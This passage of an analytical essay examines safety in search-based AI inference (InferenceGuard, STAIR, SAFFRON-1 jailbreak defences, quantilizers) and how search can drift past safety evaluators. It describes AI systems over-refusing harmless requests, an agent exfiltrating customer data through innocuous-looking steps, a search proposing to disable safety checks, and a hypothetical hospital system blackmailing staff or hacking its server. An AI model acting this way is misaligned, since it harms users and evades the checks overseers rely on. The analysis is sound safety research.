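| Alpaca, best of 500 | 52.2%, 6.04 | 65.7%, 7.78 |
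| Alpaca, beam search with 128 candidates | 50.2%, 6.58 | 58.9%, 8.29 |
| Beaver, best of 200 | 85.8%, 6.61 | 97.8%, 9.01 |
| Beaver, beam search with 128 candidates | 87.4%, 8.63 | 97.4%, 10.31 |

The veto did better on both measures in every row. With Alpaca and beam search, the weighted sum had a lower average harm cost (−1.02, versus 0.64 for the veto), but more of its answers exceeded the budget. It reduced helpfulness to make already safe answers safer, while allowing some helpful answers to exceed the budget.

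The comparison favours the veto somewhat, because its safety test is the same rule that the veto enforces. Ji and colleagues also used one weight for nearly all the weighted sums. When they doubled it for Alpaca's best-of-500, the share of safe answers rose by less than two points and helpfulness fell from 6.04 to 5.51. A larger weight would probably not have closed the gap in that case.

The complete system adds a small network that predicts whether an unfinished answer will end within budget. If no candidate is safe, the system draws new ones while avoiding the tokens that failed. It kept 91.0% of Alpaca's answers and all of Beaver's within budget, but Alpaca's helpfulness fell to 6.81, from 8.29 for beam search with a veto alone.

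Ji and colleagues prove that their approach is safe "almost surely" (with probability one). The theorem applies to an optimal policy and assumes that some policy can always stay within budget. A real search has a limited number of candidates, and if all exceed the budget after the last retry, InferenceGuard continues with them anyway. This may explain some of Alpaca's remaining 9%. A veto therefore needs a safe alternative, such as a standard refusal or a question to a person.

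The proof also assumes that harm costs are never negative, so an answer cannot regain budget it has used. The cost model's averages were often negative, so it violates this assumption unless the system adjusts its outputs. More importantly, the same cost model guided the search and measured the results. Beaver's 100% means that the cost model rated every answer acceptable, but people might still find some of them harmful.

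### STAIR

A single score can also work as a veto if its terms have limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, use a tree search whose score for a finished answer is

R = S·H + 2S

where S is safety and H is helpfulness, both between −1 and 1. The formula equals S(H + 2), and H + 2 is always positive, so R is positive for every safe answer and negative for every unsafe one. Among safe answers, more helpfulness raises the score. Among unsafe answers it lowers the score, since better instructions for doing harm are worse.

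This ordering holds for finished answers but can fail for the steps that lead to them. STAIR mostly follows standard MCTS, so it averages the scores of the answers reached from each step. Suppose S is 1 for safe answers and −1 for unsafe ones. If a step leads to a safe and fully helpful answer 80% of the time and to detailed harmful instructions 20% of the time, its average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. A step that always leads to an unhelpful refusal averages 1. The search ranks the risky step higher, and would do so as long as fewer than a third of its answers were unsafe.

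Averaging the scores turns the veto back into a weighted sum. The search could instead give each step the worst score below it, as some document retrieval systems do, according to Wei and colleagues. But then one mistaken safety rating would rule out a good step. Alternatively, the search could record the share of unsafe answers separately and reject steps where that share is too high.

STAIR uses this search mainly to produce training data. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to reason in marked steps, using fewer than 20,000 examples written by GPT-4o. The model then ran searches with a budget of 200 and four candidate steps per node, and rated its own finished answers for safety and helpfulness. Training made the higher-valued steps more probable, and the team repeated the process three times. They also trained a process reward model on the search trees that accounts for safety,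 and used it to guide beam search when the final model answered questions.

| Stage, starting from Llama-3.1-8B | Resistance to jailbreaks (0 to 1) | Wins against GPT-4 on general requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.41 | 25.6% |
| After fine-tuning on written examples | 0.65 | 31.2% |
| After three rounds of search and training | 0.88 | 38.7% |
| With beam search added | 0.94 | more than 3 points higher |

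A jailbreak is an input designed to get around a model's safety training. About half the improvement in jailbreak resistance before beam search came from the written examples, which involved no tree search. The later rounds still added a substantial 0.23, and the model became more helpful at the same time.

Because the model rates its own answers, it may miss the same kinds of harm when judging answers as when proposing them. More search would not correct this, and training on the results could reinforce it. The jailbreak tests partly address this concern because they don't rely on the model's ratings, but they cover only known types of attack.

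### Why ordinary search did poorly in SAFFRON-1

Search methods that work well for mathematics do not necessarily work well for safety. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) used them to defend Llama 3 8B against a jailbreak, with the small safety classifier Llama Guard 3 1B as the evaluator. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests when each search used the same amount of computation.

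| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| MCTS | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Every search method helped, but best-of-N helped more than the tree searches. Qiu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the computation that evaluation requires. Best-of-N scores each answer once, when it is finished, whereas a tree search scores many unfinished ones. They also note that answers to safety-related requests are too open-ended for majority voting, which often helps in mathematics. This explains less of the gap, because the best-of-N they tested doesn't use majority voting either.

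SAFFRON-1 reduces computation by replacing the evaluator with one that scores every possible next token in a single pass. Qiu and colleagues trained this evaluator on 4 million safety scores from Llama Guard, and most of its predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's on a scale from −10 to 10. The search also rejects any token that never appeared in the evaluator's training data, because the evaluator's scores for those tokens are unreliable.

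Qiu and colleagues also claim that more exploration makes the ordinary searches less efficient. Doubling the number of continuations in beam search from two to four cut successful attacks from 78.1% to 56.2%, but raised computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. They measure efficiency as log(L/C)/A, where C is the computation, A is the rate of successful attacks and L is a limit they set at 500 trillion. At that limit, the doubling lowers efficiency from 1.80 to 0.80, but at a limit of 10,000 trillion it would raise efficiency from 5.6 to 6.1. Their claim therefore depends on the chosen limit, unlike the comparison at equal computation.

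A wider search made SAFFRON-1 safer, but 33.6% of attacks on the HEx-PHI requests still succeeded at a width of 64. If the model had a 10.3% chance of answering each request safely, 64 independent answers and a perfect evaluator would reduce that rate to 0.1%. The model probably almost never answers some of the requests safely, so even a good evaluator has nothing safe to select for those requests. The classifier's errors and the similarity of candidates within one search could also keep the rate high.

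The answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, so the results don't show how well the search would control a long answer or a plan.

### Harm that no single step shows

An agent might copy a customer list to a temporary folder, compress the folder and upload the file to a public website. Copying and compressing are routine, and even the upload looks harmless if the evaluator has no information about the file's contents. If a safety model gives each step a penalty of zero, a safety budget like InferenceGuard's will never run out.

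Formal rules about the order of actions can catch some of these cases. Wei and colleagues describe CEDAR, which restricts an agent to sequences of actions that satisfy a written specification. For example, a specification could forbid uploads to a public site after the agent has opened customer records. Such a rule doesn't require a learned safety score, but it only stops sequences that someone anticipated.

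The meaning of a sentence can also depend on what follows it. Kakkar and colleagues give the example of a model writing that an activity is illegal, which is caution if a refusal follows but a disclaimer that changes nothing if harmful instructions follow. If a search scores the sentence as soon as the model writes it, the score cannot take into account what comes next.

One dataset contains 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces in which open models at least partly complied with harmful requests. In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse for complying. An evaluator that checks only for these warning signs would usually miss the transition to harmful content, so evaluators have to recognise the content itself.

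Detectors separated harmful sentences from others fairly well. Among those that use a model's internal activations, the best kind scored above 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. When classifying sentences into all 16 categories, these detectors reached at most about 0.50, while a small language model fine-tuned on the dataset reached 0.64. Part of this weakness comes from missing context, because the detectors classified each sentence separately, whereas the model that assigned most of the labels received the whole trace.

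### Errors in the veto

Small error rates add up when a veto checks every step. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, it will reject about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of harmless 50-sentence traces. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more harmful sentences through.

The more plans a search samples, the more likely it is that a harmful one will get past a safety veto. Suppose 10% of a proposer's plans are harmful, the veto misses 1% of those, and the task evaluator ranks harmful plans highest. Each sample then has a 0.1% chance of being a harmful plan that passes, and the chance of at least one among 1,000 samples is about 63%. The search will select such a plan, because the veto has no further effect on a plan it has allowed. A system could also penalize plans that barely pass, but this would not help with harmful plans that the safety model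 rates as entirely safe.

### Safety scores and refusals

A system that refuses every request gets a perfect score on many safety tests. Three of the four harmlessness tests in STAIR count refusals of harmful requests, so they cannot distinguish good judgement from constant refusal. STAIR therefore also reports general performance. One baseline method raised Llama's resistance to jailbreaks from 0.41 to 0.73, but its score on a privacy test fell from 0.42 to 0.05, partly because it refused harmless questions about privacy.

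Search can produce the same result without any training. When Ji and colleagues ran a token-by-token search with the cost model but not the reward model, 81.6% of Alpaca's answers were safe, but average helpfulness fell from 6.15 to 0.19. Many answers from this family of searches were very short, which leaves little text for the cost model to penalise. SAFFRON-1's evaluator also scores only safety. Qiu and colleagues give examples of helpful refusals, but their measured success rates cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how often the search would refuse harmless ones.

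An agent can cause harm by refusing too late. If it stops halfway through moving a database, it may leave the records incomplete in both places. A safety evaluator for plans would have to score the consequences of both stopping and continuing at each step.

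## Whether a safe proposer makes a safe search

Suppose a developer trains a language model until it almost never suggests anything harmful, then uses it to propose the actions in a search. One argument is that the search will be about as safe as the model, because the proposer determines what the system does. A rival argument is that the evaluator determines this, so the search will drift towards harm anyway.

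### The argument that the proposer governs

1. Every action the system takes comes from the proposer.
2. Training has made harmful actions rare in the proposer.
3. The evaluator only reorders what the proposer suggests.
4. So the system stays within the proposer's trained dispositions.

If the search works on text and the proposer stays fixed, every step comes from the proposer, but a combination of steps can still be harmful. As in the five-step example, a search can combine fairly ordinary steps into a plan that is far outside the proposer's usual behaviour and that the proposer alone would write in full only once in 100,000 tries.

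Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar problem in a reply to Christiano, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagines many small agents that together carry out a mathematical optimisation method. None of them understands the method or the thoughts it serves, so none can tell whether the whole system is using it for good or evil. Yudkowsky concludes that a system of aligned parts is not always aligned, and that Christiano needs a narrower assumption. Likewise, the agent that compresses a folder of customer records before uploading it cannot tell from any single step whether the whole sequence is harmful.

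The fix is to check the whole plan before the system acts. This takes more computation, because the check can run only after the search has finished a plan, and each rejected plan requires another search. If the evaluator steers the search towards plans that fail the check 90% of the time, the system needs ten searches on average to find one it may carry out. In some tasks, the system also can't complete a plan before it acts. An agent negotiating a contract has to read each reply before it knows its next step, so it can check only what it has done so far and a forecast of the rest.

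A proposer that rarely suggests harmful actions in ordinary plans may suggest them more often during a search, because the search takes it to partial plans that it would seldom write by itself. Suppose a model proposes disabling a safety check in 1 of 100,000 ordinary plans, but in 1 of 50 plans that already contain three shortcuts. If the evaluator keeps rewarding shortcuts, the search will reach plans of the second kind, where ten candidates for the next step will include the harmful one about 18% of the time.

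*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) gives a much more general reason to doubt such measurements. Soares imagines a developer that trains AI systems in games and simulations to follow instructions and accept being shut down. Once the systems become capable far outside those environments, he expects them to keep their skills but stop behaving this way. He argues that training pushes systems towards general competence because they learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, and he sees no comparable force pushing their objectives towards the ones people intended.

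Soares's claim matters to the argument only because, if he is right, a proposer's good record in training is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The proposer would then be unsafe even without a search. Soares doesn't discuss tree search, proposers or evaluators himself.

His main analogy is human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects arguments that infer a sudden leap in AI capabilities from that history. Others hold that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of both positions, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems are and how closely people supervise them. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic.

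A developer can resolve part of this dispute for a particular search by measurement. The developer can sample the next steps that the proposer suggests for partial plans the search reaches at its full budget, rather than the proposer's answers to users' prompts. This would give the relevant rate of unsafe proposals in familiar environments, but it would not settle what happens in new ones.

Even an accurate estimate of how often the proposer produces a harmful plan doesn't make the search safe unless the rate is low enough for the amount of searching. If a harmful plan has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting it, the N·p bound allows best-of-N up to 100 samples. A stepwise search reaches its limit sooner, since choosing among three candidates at each of five steps can multiply a plan's probability by 3⁵, or 243. Limiting the search budget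 gives up whatever a longer search would have found. Stopping AlphaProof at 2 minutes of computation instead of 12 hours would have lowered the share of past Olympiad problems it solved by about ten percentage points.

The remaining premise is that the evaluator only reorders the model's suggestions. This is true of best-of-N but false of stepwise search, because the model writes each new step from the text the evaluator has already selected.

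*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) comes close to defending the premise, though it mainly disputes an argument that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly plan to gain power. One example is a hospital system that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope argue that avoiding lawsuits need not be the system's overall goal, because its behaviour depends on both the language model's prior and the classifier's scores. They compare the classifier's effect to a Bayesian update on that prior.

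The comparison is apt, but a strong enough update can overwhelm a prior. If a plan starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the evidence favours it by 100,000 to 1, it ends up at about 50%. The system will stay near the proposer's dispositions only if something limits the size of the update.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed such a limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, uses the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether this causes a crash to illustrate the problem.

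A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the choices of careful people or the output of a safety-trained model. It also needs a utility function U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the probability under D, and picks one of these at random in proportion to D. An action it keeps has the probability

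Q(a) = D(a) / q

and every other action has a probability of zero, except that an action on the boundary may keep part of its share. With q = 1, the quantilizer simply imitates D. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that always takes the best action in D's support.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under D. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, it follows that

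E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing actions from D. This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. If a trusted trader's trades each do an average of $10 of damage to the wider market, a quantilizer with q = 1% does at most $1,000 of damage per trade on average, even if its utility function counts only profits.

Best-of-100 has the same limit of 100, but the limit rises with each additional sample, while a quantilizer's limit stays where the developer sets it. In practice, a program can quantilize by drawing many plans and picking at random from the top 1%. The table compares the two methods when a harmful plan has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and scores highest. The average scores exclude that plan and assume the other plans' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

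| Plans drawn | Harmful plan chosen, best-of-N | Harmful plan chosen, quantilizer | Average score, best-of-N | Average score, quantilizer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 75 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 89 | 77 |
| 1,000,000 | about 100% | 0.1% | 99 | 77 |

*When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's further result that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of any method that keeps every action's probability within a given multiple of its probability under D. This is why the quantilizer scores slightly higher than best-of-100, which scores 75, although both can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it is under D.

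The loss in capability is the difference between 77 and 99. A quantilizer limits rare brilliant plans as much as rare harmful ones, as does a penalty for leaving the prior. If AlphaGo had quantilized its human-trained policy with q = 1%, it would have played move 37 at most 1% of the time. Setting q to 1 in 10,000 would have let it play the move every time, but would also have let it take a harmful action every time if the policy gave that action a probability of 1 in 10,000.

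The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution D is. A one-in-a-million catastrophe costing $10 billion adds $10,000 to the expected harm of every action drawn from D, and a quantilizer with q = 1% could raise this to $1 million. The bound gives no protection against anything that happens under D with probability q or more. If a careful engineer forgets to test the backups 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 1% might never test them, because skipping the test saves time and raises the score.

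The random draw has to cover whole plans, because a system that quantilizes each of five steps with q = 10% can multiply a plan's probability by 10⁵ even though every step stays within its tenfold limit. Drawing whole plans gives up the stepwise selection that lets tree search use much less compute than sampling complete answers.

Under these conditions, the argument that the proposer governs the system is valid. If the proposer gives harmful plans a total probability of p, and the search multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q, the system chooses a harmful plan with probability at most p/q.

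### The argument that the evaluator governs

1. Selection by the evaluator gets stronger as the search budget grows.
2. The evaluator scores success alone.
3. Harmful routes sometimes succeed best.
4. So the system drifts towards harmful routes as the budget grows.

Christiano comes close to this conclusion in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, where he warns about using MCTS to pursue a simple real-world goal. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* likewise expects most of the danger to come from direct optimisation, such as MCTS, rather than from larger generative models.

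*Proposal*, a post that recommends MCTS over a language model for alignment research, treats the evaluator's control as an advantage. Its author finds it hard to understand the goals of agents made by training a model on human feedback or by asking it to predict what an agent would do. If a search made the system behave approximately like a maximiser of a known function, researchers could read its goal from that function. They would still have to find out how the search exploits the evaluator's errors, which are not written down anywhere.

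Under the usual rules, selection gets stronger as the search budget grows, because PUCT gives the prior less weight and best-of-N draws more candidates. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Belrose denied that planning would take a system "arbitrarily" far from its prior, arguing that computation is costly and a developer would run only as many simulations as good performance requires. A commenter replied that a capable system will keep searching as long as further planning improves its results.

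Both sides accept that the search stops when another sample would cost more than it is expected to earn, so the price of computation matters. Suppose a harmful plan earns $1,000 more than the best honest one and appears in 1 of 100,000 samples. One more sample adds at most 1 cent of expected earnings. Searching for that plan isn't worthwhile at 5 cents per sample, but it is at a tenth of a cent. A fall in prices could therefore make a safe system unsafe without any change to its proposer or evaluator.

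A fixed penalty for moving away from the prior would stop selection from strengthening indefinitely. PUCT's penalty shrinks as the search grows, so it can't do this. A better choice is the reversed penalty, KL(y, P), with a constant λ, which makes each plan's probability proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

With this penalty, unlike with a quantilizer, a high enough score can make even a very improbable plan likely. If a plan has a prior of 1 in 100,000 and all the others have equal scores, scoring 5λ higher than them raises its probability to only 0.15%, but scoring 12λ higher raises it to 62%. The penalty is therefore reliable only if scores have an upper limit and λ is large compared with their range. A large λ also reduces what the system gains from genuine improvements.

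Developers can train the evaluator to score safety as well as success. This can make the system much less helpful, as it did for Alpaca under the full InferenceGuard system. A safety model that gives low scores to unfamiliar plans reduces helpfulness more than you would expect from its average error rate, because much of the purpose of a search is to find unfamiliar plans that work.

Belrose and Pope doubt that harmful plans will score best. They argue that, however large N is, the hospital system would not choose to blackmail the administration into cancelling all surgery, or to hack the server that hosts it. The classifier learned from historical plans, so it gives extreme scores to the simple features that distinguished safe plans from risky ones. A plan full of cleaning and checking would show those features more strongly than one that mentions blackmail. They expect the search to find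 plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

Their argument is convincing for classifiers of this kind, though patients who never get their operation also come to harm. It doesn't apply to evaluators that measure actual outcomes, such as the answer checker that gives a perfect score to a break-in. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the essay, adds that a system with a good model of the world and better planning methods might find radical new hospital policies that work, instead of failing far from its training data.

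Even when harmful routes work, a larger search budget raises their share of the system's successes only if they score higher than honest ones. Suppose the evaluator only passes or fails each plan, and the system picks at random among the plans that pass. If 10% of samples are honest successes and 0.001% are harmful ones, about 1 in 10,000 of the successful plans it picks is harmful. On a much harder task, where honest successes make up only 0.0001% of samples and harmful ones still make up 0.001%, the harmful share is 91%. A larger budget doesn't change these shares, but it makes the system succeed more often on hard tasks, where most of its successes are harmful.

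Limiting the score therefore works as a fix where plans that honestly succeed are reasonably common. The drawback is that the search no longer favors a better plan over one that just reaches the limit.

### Using the proposer as its own judge

Christiano's alternative to MCTS is to let a policy "think longer", which might mean breaking a question into parts, answering them separately and combining the results. The same model then both proposes and judges, so no separate standard could pull the search away from the model's dispositions. Christiano thinks this might work if the starting policy is close enough to aligned and in some sense "wants" to be aligned.

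This removes a source of both danger and correction. A commenter on his post points out that someone eventually wins a simulated game of Go, even if both players move at random, so the result gives AlphaGo Zero's policy an external check. A model guided only by its own judgments has no such check, which is also the weakness of STAIR's self-rated answers.

Repeating the process also requires training a new model on the results of the longer thinking. Another commenter calls making that step safe the hardest part of the scheme, because ordinary supervised learning does not ensure that the new model keeps the old one's dispositions. The same commenter guessed that there was a 10% chance that a safe version would take at most five times as long to develop as an unrestricted system of similar ability, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long.
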